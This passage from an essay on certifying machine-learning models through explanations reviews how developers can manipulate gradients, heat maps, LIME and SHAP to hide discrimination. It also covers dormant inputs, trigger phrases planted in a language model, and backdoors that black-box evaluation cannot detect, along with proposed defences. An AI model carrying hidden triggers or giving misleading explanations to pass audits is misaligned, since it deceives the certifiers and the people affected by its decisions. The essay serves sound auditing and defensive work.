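The obvious remedy is pre-registration, which means filing a plan before seeing the results. Regulators already require it for the statistical analysis of drug trials. An applicant's plan would state the claim that the explanation should support and name the explanation method, its baseline or neighbourhood, and the rule for selecting example inputs. It would also list the model types and settings the applicant will search, and the criterion for choosing among the results. For methods that involve chance, Hinns and colleagues recommend declaring in advance either a set of random seeds or a fixed procedure for combining the results from several seeds. They also recommend setting the computing budget in runs rather than hours, because a faster machine can complete more runs in an hour.

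Chou and colleagues consider pre-registration easy for a one-off analysis but difficult for a service whose developers update the model constantly. For such services they propose keeping dated versions, so that a dispute about a decision concerns the version that made it. An aircraft component is closer to the one-off case, because the certifier approves a particular version. Even so, a development team will find faults it didn't foresee. A sensible rule would let the team depart from its pre-registered plan if it explains why and also reports the results of the original analysis.

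A more serious difficulty is that an applicant can rehearse before registering a plan. In a drug trial, the analysts can file their plan before any patient has produced data. An applicant usually has the data, and often the trained model, long before the certifier is involved, so the team could try every method in private and then register the one that gave the best result. The certifier can make this harder by asking for the plan before training begins, and by choosing the seeds and example inputs herself after the plan is filed. These steps would stop an applicant who relies on a lucky run, but not one who has found a method that consistently makes the model look better than it is, just as the surrogates of Aïvodji and colleagues continued to look fair on new people.

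A plan can also commit the applicant to a poor method. If the plan specifies guided backpropagation for the sign detector, the applicant can follow it honestly and still submit maps that hardly depend on the upper layers. Hinns and colleagues therefore want each industry to agree on standard procedures, and Goethals and colleagues want governments to decide which method to use in each situation. Either arrangement would take the choice of method away from the applicant, but the applicant would then know, before training the model, which explanation the certifier would examine.

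## Models with the same outputs and different explanations

An applicant who knows before training which explanation the certifier will examine can train the model to give a convenient one. The model can keep the same outputs on realistic inputs, so accuracy tests won't reveal the change. Rerunning the explanation method won't reveal it either, because the method will return the same convenient explanation.

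### What the data leave open

A greyscale image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 1,024 numbers, and most combinations of those numbers look like static. Images of handwritten digits occupy only a small part of the space of possible images, and this part is called the data manifold. The number of input features is $D$, and the dimension of the manifold is $d$, the number of independent directions in which a realistic input can change slightly and stay realistic. Usually $d$ is far smaller than $D$.

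Training and test data can determine a model's outputs on the manifold, and therefore its slopes along the manifold. They hardly constrain its slopes in the other $D - d$ directions, because realistic inputs never differ in those directions. The gradient combines the slopes in all $D$ directions, so most of it may have little to do with the model's outputs on realistic inputs.

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much of a gradient lies along the data manifold. They generated a version of MNIST with exactly 10 dimensions in a space of 1,024 and trained a network on it to over 99% accuracy. The part of the gradient along the manifold was on average 0.31 times as long as the whole gradient, compared with about $\sqrt{10/1024}$, or 0.1, for a random vector. The gradient therefore reflects the data to some degree, but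 only about a tenth of its squared length lay along the manifold.

Nobody had tampered with this network. The share of its gradients along the manifold rose early in training and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Bordt and colleagues also prove that good test results can't rule the problem out. They construct a classification task on which a classifier with no test errors has gradients entirely off the manifold for nearly half of all inputs.

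### Almost any heat map for the same outputs

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved how far an applicant could exploit this freedom. Take a classifier $g$ whose slopes are bounded, and any target heat map $h$, which may differ from input to input. Then there is another classifier $\tilde{g}$ that gives exactly the same output as $g$ at every point of the data manifold, and whose gradient there satisfies

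$$\frac{1}{D} \sum_{i=1}^{D} \left( \frac{\partial \tilde{g}}{\partial x_i} - h_i \right)^2 \leq \frac{d}{D}.$$

The proof first chooses coordinates near a data point so that $x_1, \dots, x_d$ run along the manifold and the remaining coordinates are zero on it. In these coordinates the new classifier is

$$\tilde{g}(x) = g(x_1, \dots, x_d, 0, \dots, 0) + \sum_{i=d+1}^{D} h_i\, x_i.$$

On the manifold, the added sum is zero, so the outputs agree. In each direction off the manifold, the slope equals the target value $h_i$. A standard technique from geometry joins the pieces for different data points into one smooth function. If we rescale the slopes and the target to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, each of the $d$ directions along the manifold adds at most 1 to the sum of squared errors, and the others add nothing. Dividing by $D$ gives the bound, which is just under 0.01 for a 10-dimensional manifold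 and 1,024 pixels.

The bound measures error in coordinates that follow the manifold, so it doesn't always hold for pixels. Suppose all $D$ features always have the same value, so that $d = 1$, and the model's gradient is 0.5 for every feature. Any model with the same outputs must have a gradient with the same sum. A target of −0.5 for every feature is therefore out of reach, and the lowest possible mean squared error is 1, not $1/D$. Most explanation maps an applicant might want won't run into this problem, since on average only $d/D$ of a random map's squared length lies along the manifold. But the applicant can't change the slopes that the data determine.

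Anders and colleagues prove similar results for gradient times input and for one form of layer-wise relevance propagation, but they rely on experiments for integrated gradients on neural networks.

### A bank that appears to lend on income

In their loan example, a bank scores people on gender (1 for a man, −1 for a woman) and income (scaled from 0 to 1). The weights are 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. The bank then adds a third feature, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income. For every real person, 0.4 × income − tax is zero, so the bank can add 1,000 times that expression to the score without changing anybody's result.

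| | Original model | Rearranged model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for gender, income, tax | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | (0.9, 400.1, −1000) |
| Score of a woman with income 1 | −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8 | −0.9 + 400.1 − 400 = −0.8 |
| Her gradient times input | (−0.9, 0.1, 0) | (−0.9, 400.1, −400) |
| Gender's share of the absolute total | 90% | 0.1% |

Gender's attribution is −0.9 for both models, and only its rank changes in the new explanation. Anders and colleagues still conclude that the new explanation highlights the two financial features and not gender. Gender seems to disappear because they scale each explanation to a total of 1 before plotting it. A certifier who asked for the unscaled numbers would see the unchanged −0.9 and might also notice that the two financial attributions nearly cancel, leaving 0.1.

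The bank could hide its use of gender completely if its form also recorded a title, such as Mr or Ms, that always matched gender. It could then move the weight of 0.9 from gender to title, and the attribution for gender would be exactly zero. The tax trick can't do this because tax carries no information about gender.

In this example the certifier could easily find the discrimination from a list of past decisions, without an explanation. If the bank lends whenever the score is above zero, it accepts every man and refuses every woman, because income can never add more than 0.1. A smaller weight on gender would be harder to spot in the decisions.

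The rearranged model is also fragile. If the government raised the tax rate to 0.41, a man with income 1 would score −9 instead of 1, and the bank would refuse him. Even at the old rate, recording the woman's tax as 0.399 instead of 0.400 would raise her score by 1 and get her the loan. In general, the further real inputs are from the manifold, the less a certification applicant can change the model's slopes away from it without affecting the outputs.

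### Heat maps that show the number 42

Anders and colleagues also produced image classifiers for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 whose heat maps show the number 42 whatever is in the picture. The structural similarity between the heat maps and the target picture was about 0.8. They report an accuracy change of about 0.2 percentage points, which is roughly right for the first two datasets, but by their own figures accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points from 92.5%. An applicant could easily pass off a loss of that size as normal variation between training runs.

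Any certifier would be suspicious of a map that always shows 42, but not of one that always outlines the No Entry sign, and the theorem applies equally to both. The randomisation test probably wouldn't expose the false picture, because the picture comes from the trained weights and should disappear when somebody scrambles them.

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier attack that makes barely visible changes to the image and leaves the model unchanged. A certifier can defend against this by supplying her own images, but that doesn't work against a manipulated model, which gives the false explanation even for ordinary images the applicant has never seen.

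*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the underlying problem in statistical terms. A model's behaviour on the data doesn't determine its attribution, because a change to the model can preserve the behaviour and still alter the attribution. Two very different explanations can therefore fit the same behaviour equally well.

### A change that no input can reveal

A second way to change a gradient leaves the class probabilities the same for every possible input, realistic or not. A classifier usually computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function to every logit therefore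 changes the logits and their gradients but not the probabilities.

Suppose the logit for "runway" is $x_1$ and the logit for "no runway" is $-x_1$. Adding $5x_2$ to both changes the gradient of the "runway" logit from (1, 0) to (1, 5), so $x_2$ now looks like the most important feature, although it has no effect on the probabilities.

Explanation software is vulnerable to this because it conventionally explains the logits, as Anders and colleagues note. The change doesn't affect the gradient of the difference between the two logits, which stays at (2, 0), or the gradients of the training loss. A certifier should therefore ask for explanations of probabilities or of differences between classes, which takes little work. Srinivas and Fleuret make the same recommendation for tests that delete pixels and record how the output changes. This doesn't protect against the manipulation of slopes off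 the manifold, which can also affect the probabilities' gradients.

### Projecting the explanation onto the data

Anders and colleagues propose to remove the part of the explanation that the data don't determine. If $P$ is the projection onto the directions along the manifold at $x$, the projected explanation is

$$\hat{h}(x) = P\, \frac{\partial g}{\partial x}.$$

Two models that agree everywhere on the manifold also have the same slopes along it, so their projected gradients are identical.

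For the loan models, the realistic inputs form a plane on which 0.4 × income − tax = 0. The vector $n = (0, 0.4, -1)$ is perpendicular to that plane, and its squared length is 1.16. To project the weights $w$, subtract the part that points along $n$:

$$Pw = w - \frac{w \cdot n}{1.16}\, n.$$

For the original weights, $w \cdot n$ is 0.04, and the projection gives (0.9, 0.086, 0.034). The rearranged weights differ only by 1,000 times $n$, which the projection removes, so they give the same result. The gender component is again clearly the largest.

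The projected gradient doesn't show which of two interchangeable features the model uses. If title always matches gender, each gets 0.45, whether the bank put the weight on title or on gender. That is reasonable if the certifier wants to know how the bank treats real people, but less so if the law forbids gender as an input.

Nobody knows $P$ for images, so it has to be estimated. For MNIST and Fashion MNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat 30-dimensional surface through each image and its nearest neighbours in the training data. This failed for CIFAR-10, where a photograph's nearest neighbours show different scenes rather than slight variations of the same one. They instead trained autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image to a short code and reconstruct it, and used the reconstruction to find the directions along the manifold. The computation took about 48 hours on four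 graphics processors. They say the same task for ImageNet would be challenging and take a lot of computation, and a runway camera also produces larger images than those in CIFAR-10.

With these estimates, the projected maps of the original and manipulated networks looked much alike. Anders and colleagues could still manipulate the projected maps directly, though less successfully than ordinary maps. The applicant could also get the estimate of $P$ wrong or choose one that suits the result. A certifier would therefore want to make her own estimate, which requires a lot of data that the applicant hadn't selected.

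Projecting a heat map onto the manifold also makes it more plausible, whether or not it is faithful. When Bordt and colleagues showed people the two parts of a heat map separately, people judged the part along the manifold to be more structured in 580 of 600 comparisons, and never the part off it. But a random vector along the manifold also looks structured, even though it has nothing to do with the model. Bordt and colleagues consider lying along the manifold necessary for a good explanation, but not sufficient.

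An alternative is to train the model so that its ordinary gradient needs less correction. In experiments by Bordt and colleagues, adversarial training, which includes images altered to mislead the network, raised the share of the gradient along the manifold from 0.31 to 0.68. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) gives a theoretical reason: a model's gradients lie along the manifold if and only if the model is robust to changes off it. Adversarial training could be more useful to a certifier than projection because it improves the model's behaviour as well as its heat maps.

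### A reliable and an unreliable model with the same test results

Behaviour off the manifold matters if the system will ever encounter inputs there. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (August 2026), Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis present what they call a separation theorem about this risk. They consider every measure that depends only on the inputs, the true labels and the model's outputs on the certification data. These measures include accuracy, calibration (whether predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time) and coverage (for models that return a set of possible labels, how often the set contains the right one).

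They compare models by their sensitivity. Let $\varphi_f$ be the list of the model's average absolute slopes, one per feature, over some reference inputs, and let $\varphi_0$ be a reference profile. Their measure of fidelity is the cosine similarity

$$F(f) = \frac{\varphi_f \cdot \varphi_0}{\|\varphi_f\|\,\|\varphi_0\|}.$$

The theorem is that for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1 and any $\gamma$ between 0 and ½, there are two models $f$ and $f'$ such that

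- every measure of predictions on the certification data is the same for both,
- $F(f) = 1$ but $F(f') \leq 1 - \beta$, and
- after deployment, $f'$ is less accurate than $f$ by at least $\gamma$.

The proof adds a dormant input $v$ that is zero throughout the certification data. The reliable model gives $v$ zero weight, and the unreliable model gives it a weight $W$. In the taxi warning example, the reliable model is $3x_1 - x_2$, the unreliable model is $3x_1 - x_2 - 10v$, and $v$ comes from a sensor that read 0 in every test. The two models therefore give the same score in every test. Their sensitivity profiles are (3, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 10), so with the first as the reference, $F$ drops from 1 to 0.30. For the aircraft at speed 2 and distance 1, both models give a score of 5 while the sensor reads 0. If the sensor reads 1, the unreliable model's score falls to −5 and the crew gets no warning.

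Shakhovska and colleagues checked the construction on simulated data with a weight of 8 on the dormant input. Both models had accuracy of 0.82 and coverage of 0.88 on the certification data. Once the dormant input became active, the compromised model's accuracy fell to 0.41.

An input that is exactly zero in every test is an idealisation, so they also let $v$ vary slightly, with standard deviation $\varepsilon$. Up to $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two models' coverage differed by less than 0.005, while the gap in fidelity stayed near 0.4. As realistic examples of dormant inputs, Shakhovska and colleagues mention planted triggers, sensor channels that only become active under stress, and misleading features that are rare in the training data but common later.

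A monitor that receives only the outputs on certification data therefore flags the unreliable model exactly as often as it falsely flags the reliable one. Bilodeau and colleagues proved the same limit for SHAP and integrated gradients when they are used to infer a model's behaviour near one input. Both proofs rely on changing the model in a region that the evidence doesn't cover.

Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that certification against this kind of failure needs evidence about the model's internals. They are right that a certifier shouldn't rely on test results alone. But the theorem doesn't show that explanations provide the missing evidence, and the loan example gives a reason to doubt that they do.

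| Evidence | Original and rearranged loan models | Taxi warnings without and with the dormant input |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on realistic data | Same | Same |
| Raw gradient | Very different, though every real person gets the same score | Different, which reveals the risk |
| Projected gradient | Same | Same, so the risk stays hidden |
| SHAP, with features treated as independent | Very different | Same, so the risk stays hidden |
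| Output after changing one feature alone | Different | Different |

Projection removes every direction in which realistic inputs don't vary, including the dormant input's, so the projected gradient misses that input. This defence against manipulated explanations discards the only part of the gradient that could have revealed the dormant input to the certifier. SHAP gives the dormant input a score of 0 because its value equals its average, as happened with distance in the original taxi warning. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also gives it a score of 0.

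The raw gradient distinguishes the two models here only because the unreliable model is linear. If its $-10v$ term were instead $-20\max(0, v - 0.5)$, it would still be 0 at $v = 0$ and −10 at $v = 1$, but its slope would be zero at every certification input. Both the outputs and the gradients of the two models would then match on those inputs.

### Where the reference profile comes from

$F$ measures how closely a model's profile resembles a reference profile, so its value as evidence depends on who supplies the reference. It doesn't measure faithfulness in the usual sense. The gradient of the unreliable taxi warning is perfectly faithful, since it correctly gives the weight of −10.

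In the experiments, Shakhovska and colleagues used a model they knew to be clean. A certifier has no such model. If she had one, she would presumably approve it instead. If the applicant supplies the reference, it may come from the compromised model itself, in which case $F$ will be 1. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so she can't tell from a low value which of the two models has the problem.

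A certifier could train her own reference model, but the explanations of honest models often disagree. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compares SHAP rankings for pairs of models that made the same predictions, in 93,510 comparisons over 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. The disagreement was mainly between different kinds of model, such as decision trees and linear models. For one defendant whom both models rated as high risk, the tree model gave the most weight to prior convictions, while logistic regression gave the most weight to age. These pairs agreed only on the final yes or no, which is weaker agreement than in the theorems, and their underlying scores may have differed. Still, a certifier who used a linear model as her reference would often find an honest tree model suspicious.

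Another problem is that if somebody has planted a trigger in the applicant's data, a reference model trained on that data may learn it too.

### A joint certificate for predictions and explanations

Shakhovska and colleagues propose a certificate that is valid only if coverage is high enough, a lower bound on the explanation's faithfulness exceeds a threshold, and an upper bound on its instability stays below a limit. They divide the permitted probability of error among the tests of these three conditions. The certificate also records whether current conditions are within the range for which it holds, and specifies what the system should do if they aren't, such as abstain or defer to a person.

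Their experiments use a simpler version, which requires coverage of at least 0.88 and explanation drift ($1 - F$) of at most 0.20. The main dataset is 30,066 Telegram messages about war, and the task is to predict from the text which ones people forwarded most. With 2,400 training messages, coverage fell from 0.93 in January to 0.82 in May as the news changed, while drift stayed the same. When the training set shrank from 4,000 messages to 300, drift rose from 0.13 to 0.33 and coverage in January stayed above 0.90.

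Shakhovska and colleagues take this as evidence that each test catches failures the other misses. Part of this result follows from their method, because they computed drift from the weights of a model trained on January's messages, and those weights don't change with the month the model is tested on. Small training sets do have an effect, but it reflects the variation between models trained on little data. The attributions were exact for all of these linear models, including those that failed the drift test.

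The certificate did poorly in their own poisoning test. They planted a rare phrase in some of the training messages to teach the model to associate it with heavy forwarding. At the strongest setting, adding the phrase to an ordinary message made the model misclassify it 88% of the time, compared with 28% without poisoning. Coverage stayed near 0.90, and accuracy on validation messages containing the phrase rose from 0.73 to 0.89. Only explanation drift moved in the right direction, rising from 0.10 to 0.18.

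But a drift of 0.18 is below the limit of 0.20, so the joint certificate would have approved even the most heavily poisoned model. An honest model trained on 1,200 messages had a drift of 0.24 and would have failed. Lowering the limit enough to catch the poisoned model would also reject more of the honest models.

The individual attributions were more informative than the overall drift. Parts of the planted phrase accounted for ten of the twenty largest increases in attribution, so an auditor who looked at what had changed might well have found the phrase, but only if she had the clean reference model for comparison.

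In a second test, Shakhovska and colleagues planted a trigger phrase in Qwen2.5, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The phrase worked almost every time once it was in a fifth of the training examples for one class. As expected, neither coverage nor integrated gradients revealed it on clean text, because a word that isn't in the text can't receive an attribution. Drift was also at or above 0.20 without any poisoning, so a clean language model would have been refused. They report this as a boundary case and don't claim that every explanation audit will find a dormant trigger, although their title suggests a broader claim.

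### Whether more queries would find the dormant input

The separation theorem covers only tests on the certification data. An auditor who can run the model on her own inputs, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, can set $v$ to 1 for one aircraft and see the taxi warning drop from 5 to −5, without needing the gradient or the weights. For a model with 12 features, a dozen such runs would expose any single dormant input that acts as simply as this one.

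Shakhovska and colleagues write that without access to gradients, weights or activations, nobody can certify a model against this failure before deployment "under the theorem's information constraints". But those constraints rule out submitting arbitrary inputs, which companies that sell access to a model usually allow. The proof also requires reference inputs that cover every feature, including the dormant feature $v$. An auditor who has inputs with $v$ switched on can run the model on them.

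Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, makes the same distinction for a related problem, in which the developer may have trained the model on the test set. An evaluator who sees only the outputs on that test set can succeed if and only if nearly all the probability lies on a small number of distinct inputs. Talwar then considers evaluators who may submit further inputs and connects them to self-correctors, a technique from program testing. For example, if a program should compute a linear function, a tester can check its answer for $x$ against its answers for $x + r$ and $r$, where $r$ is random. This works because the tester knows what structure the right answer must have, and nobody knows that structure for a detector of No Entry signs.

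Querying has limits too, because an auditor can't try every combination of many inputs. If the model misbehaves only for one combination, gradients at ordinary inputs may not reveal it either, since the output can be flat everywhere else. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) shows that if a trigger occurs in a share $\varepsilon$ of test inputs and the evaluator draws $m$ of them, no test of outputs can reliably estimate the risk while $m\varepsilon$ stays small. With one trigger in 10,000 inputs and 10,000 draws, the evaluator has a 37% chance of never seeing it. The paper also shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain unsafe behaviour that a secret key activates and that no efficient evaluator without the key can detect from outputs.

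So for some dormant behaviours, the certifier would need to look inside the model, much as Shakhovska and colleagues recommend. A behaviour that depends on a single weight on a single input is a poor example, because it's the easiest kind to find by querying. In a linear model she could also read the weight directly. In a deep network she would need someone to interpret the internals, and that interpretation may depend on the analyst. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) studies circuits, the small sets of components that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. It varies seven defensible choices in the analysis and finds that the evidence filed with a regulator isn't robust to them. The paper acknowledges the strong objection that several circuits may produce the same behaviour, and the disagreement may only reflect which one the search happened to find. Even so, the certifier would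 have several incompatible accounts of the same model and no obvious way to choose between them.

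## Explanations computed from unrealistic inputs

LIME and Kernel SHAP have a weakness similar to that of gradient-based methods. They run the model on altered copies of the input, many of which combine feature values that never occur together in real data. Accuracy tests don't cover such inputs, but the model's behaviour on them still affects the explanation.

### How the two methods draw their probes

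Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, but the software's version for tables works differently from the one for text and images. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out its default steps for numerical features. LIME divides each feature's range into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data. To make a probe, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from a bell curve fitted to the data in that bin. It then records a 1 for each feature whose bin matches the original's and a 0 for the others. After running the model on 5,000 probes, it fits a linear function to these ones and zeros. A probe that differs from the original in $m$ bins gets the weight

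$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{m}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

where $\nu$ is a width that the user can change.

LIME draws each feature separately when it generates inputs to probe the model. Even if two features are highly correlated in the training data, Garreau and von Luxburg write, "there is no trace of it" in those inputs.

The probes aren't very local either. With ten features, the chance that a probe matches the original's bin on every feature is 1 in $4^{10}$, or about one in a million, so a set of 5,000 will hardly ever contain one. The weights do little to correct this. With $d$ features and a default width of $0.75\sqrt{d}$, a probe that differs in every bin still gets 0.41 of the full weight. (Garreau and von Luxburg give the default as $\sqrt{0.75d}$, which would make it 0.51.)

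Kernel SHAP keeps some of the original input's values and takes the rest from background data. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, note that it draws the replacement values jointly. These values are therefore consistent with one another but may not be consistent with the ones it kept. Statisticians call this marginal sampling, and it is still the norm. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used version for tree models, use marginal sampling by default.

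Suppose a lender's model estimates the risk of default from an applicant's age and years in the current job. Kernel SHAP explains the prediction for one applicant by mixing her record with a background record:

| Record | Age | Years in job | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 22 | 1 | Yes |
| Background | 55 | 30 | Yes |
| Probe that keeps her years in job | 55 | 1 | Yes |
| Probe that keeps her age | 22 | 30 | No |

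Real datasets produce similar records. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives the example of census data, where a probe can describe a husband who has never married. Engineered features make the problem worse. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, the third feature is always the product of the first two, so almost any probe that replaces only the third is impossible.

### One impossible record can move all the credit

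Let the lender's model give a risk of 0.6 to the applicant, 0.2 to the background record and 0.4 to the 55-year-old with one year in the job. Call its output for the impossible record $q$. With two features there are only two orders in which to reveal them, and the Shapley values are

$$\phi_{\text{age}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(q - 0.2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6 - 0.4) = \frac{q}{2}, \qquad \phi_{\text{job}} = 0.4 - \frac{q}{2}.$$

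If $q$ is 0, age gets no credit and years in the job get all 0.4. If $q$ is 0.8, the result is reversed. The lender will never receive an application from a 22-year-old with 30 years in a job, and no historical record constrains the model's output for one. Yet that output, $q$, alone determines which feature appears to matter. The explanation correctly summarizes the four outputs, but one of them is irrelevant to how the model treats real people.

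Unrealistic inputs can distort explanations even when nobody intends to mislead. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, generated 10,000 records, each with 20 features that were noisy readings of the same hidden state, 0 or 1. In 1% of the records, the first five features showed the opposite state. A standard outlier detector classified every record correctly, and a good explanation of an outlier should rank those five features highest. Shapley values computed in the usual way failed to rank them highest for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The errors arose because the usual method tests the detector on mixtures of records, and mixing a record in state 0 with one in state 1 creates something that looks like an outlier.

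### Discriminatory models that look innocuous

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed that a model that bases its decisions on race or gender can be disguised so that both methods produce innocuous-looking explanations. They used records of 6,172 defendants from COMPAS, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. Each original model relied only on the sensitive feature. The table shows how often that feature was no longer ranked first in explanations of held-out cases after they disguised the model.

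| Data | Sensitive feature | LIME | SHAP | SHAP, second setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime | White share of population | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | Not tested |

These percentages roughly measure how much evidence a clean explanation provides. Suppose a certifier thinks a COMPAS model is equally likely to be innocent or disguised, and that an explanation of an innocent model would never rank race first. A LIME explanation that doesn't rank race first leaves the probability of innocence at 50%, because a disguised model would always produce the same result. The same result from SHAP raises the probability to 54%, or to 60% in the second setting.

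Checking more explanations helps only if the disguise sometimes fails. If the cases are independent, the chance that race ranks first in none of ten SHAP explanations on COMPAS is 17% in the first setting and about 2% in the second. A certifier should therefore look for exceptions in hundreds of explanations rather than rely on a few. For LIME on COMPAS, no number of explanations would have revealed the disguise by this measure. In the one case that Slack and colleagues print in full, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to exactly 0.

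Models altered to fool SHAP made the same decisions as the originals on only 75% of held-out cases for Communities and Crime, 80% for German credit and 91% for COMPAS, so an applicant using one would have had to give up some of the behaviour it wanted to hide. Models altered to fool LIME matched the originals on every held-out case but did not fool SHAP. Asking for both explanations would therefore have caught them, although models altered to fool SHAP sometimes misled LIME too.

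Changing LIME's or SHAP's settings gave little protection against the disguise. On COMPAS, it worked equally well when Slack and colleagues varied LIME's width from $0.15\sqrt{d}$ to $0.95\sqrt{d}$, or summarised SHAP's background data with 5 or 15 points instead of 10. It worked even better when the background was all zeros.

As with the loan model that scored people on gender, a list of decisions would have exposed these models, but subtler discrimination would be harder to find that way. Comparing real defendants who differ in race but are otherwise similar gives firmer evidence than changing a defendant's race and running the model again, because the edited record may itself be unrealistic. In *The Unseen Hand*, Khan and Khan (2026) showed that SHAP could still be manipulated, reducing its value for a protected feature to effectively zero.

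### Detecting and discarding suspicious probes

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, propose a defence for an auditor who can only run the model. She first collects realistic records of her own and notes the model's decision on each. For any new record, she finds its nearest neighbours among them and compares two typical distances: $d_{\text{same}}$, to the neighbours that received the same decision, and $d_{\text{other}}$, to those that received a different one. The score is

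$$s = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{same}} + d_{\text{other}}}.$$

If the typical neighbour with the same decision is 3 units away and the typical neighbour with a different decision is 1 unit away, the score is 0.25. A low score means the model's decision differs from its decisions on similar real records. The auditor sets a threshold at a low percentile of the scores for real records.

She can compare the probes' scores with those of real records to find out whether a model is disguised. Carmichael and Scheirer measure the area between the two cumulative distributions, which amounts to how much lower the probes score on average. She can also repair an explanation by discarding every probe that scores below the threshold, drawing new ones until she has enough, and then running LIME or SHAP as usual. The method doesn't remove every unrealistic probe, since an impossible record stays in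 if the model's decision on it looks ordinary.

The gap in scores was always larger for the disguised models than for the undisguised model on the same data:

| Data | Method | Undisguised model | Disguised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | LIME | 0.11 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| COMPAS | SHAP | −0.02 | 0.20, 0.25 |
| German credit | LIME | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| German credit | SHAP | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | LIME | 0.09 | 0.12, 0.12 |
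| Communities and Crime | SHAP | 0.00 | 0.13, 0.12 |

Carmichael and Scheirer report detecting every disguise without false alarms with a limit between 0.00 and 0.12 for SHAP, or between 0.11 and 0.12 for LIME. The range for LIME is narrow, and they found it after seeing the results on three datasets. An auditor has to choose the limit beforehand, on data where she doesn't know the answer. She would have a reasonable margin for SHAP, but I wouldn't expect the same limit for LIME to work on a fourth dataset.

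The repair worked better than the detection for LIME. Carmichael and Scheirer measured how well each explanation's ranking matched the features the model actually used. For LIME on COMPAS, the rank correlation was 0.31 without a disguise, fell to 0.10 in the worse of two disguised cases, and returned to 0.31 with the defence. A value this low can still reflect a good ranking, because even a perfect ranking scores only 0.31 on this measure if the model uses one feature out of 30. For SHAP on COMPAS, the disguise lowered the correlation from 0.29 to 0.24, and the defence raised it to between 0.26 and 0.28.

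The defence needs little data, and its scores hardly got worse when the auditor had only a tenth of the COMPAS records. But Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that realistic records can be expensive or difficult to collect, and that running the model on so many probes may be costly. They also acknowledge that they didn't consider an applicant who uses the disguise only occasionally.

They also assume that the applicant doesn't know which explanation method the auditor will use or when the audit will take place. But in certification, the applicant knows when it submits the model, and under EASA's draft guidance it would choose the method.

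### Shapley values computed on realistic data

A more thorough reply is to change what the Shapley values average over. Let $x_S$ be the known features of the input. The two ways to define the model's output when only these are known are

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\big], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

Kernel SHAP uses the marginal version. Lundberg and Lee started from the conditional definition, before they treated the features as independent. When only the 22-year-old applicant's age is known, the conditional version would average over real 22-year-olds, so the output $q$ for the impossible record would not be included.

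Two models that agree on all realistic inputs therefore have the same conditional Shapley values. Frye and colleagues illustrated this with two neural networks that predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The networks gave the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The usual Shapley value for sex, averaged over the data, was positive for the first network and zero for the second, but the conditional values were similar for both. Conditional values also led to far fewer errors in the outlier experiment.

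Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, likewise warn that treating features as independent "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model. But whether an explanation is wrong depends on the definition it should match. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal version is correct in principle, and that Lundberg and Lee were wrong to treat it as only an approximation. To find out how an input affects a program's output, we should set that input and leave the others as they were, whereas observing an input also changes what we expect the others to be.

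The conditional version can therefore credit a feature that the model never uses, as it did in the earlier example with two identical features. With a weaker correlation, the unused feature can even get most of the credit. Take $f = x_1$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The conditional Shapley values are

$$\phi_1 = x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\rho x_2, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho x_2.$$

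With $\rho = 0.85$, $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 1$, the feature that the model uses gets an attribution of 0.075 and the one it ignores gets 0.425. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) tested this case on 500 points, and the unused feature ranked first for more than 30% of them.

Conditional values also depend on which columns the applicant includes. Kumar and colleagues consider a dataset in which one column duplicates another, and call the choice of whether to include the duplicate a "catch-22". If a model adds two independent features and the second is recorded twice, each copy gets half of that feature's original conditional Shapley value, although no prediction changes. If the features interact, even the total for the two copies can differ from the original value. Two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore reach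 different conclusions about a sensitive feature if only one of them counts a perfectly correlated feature separately.

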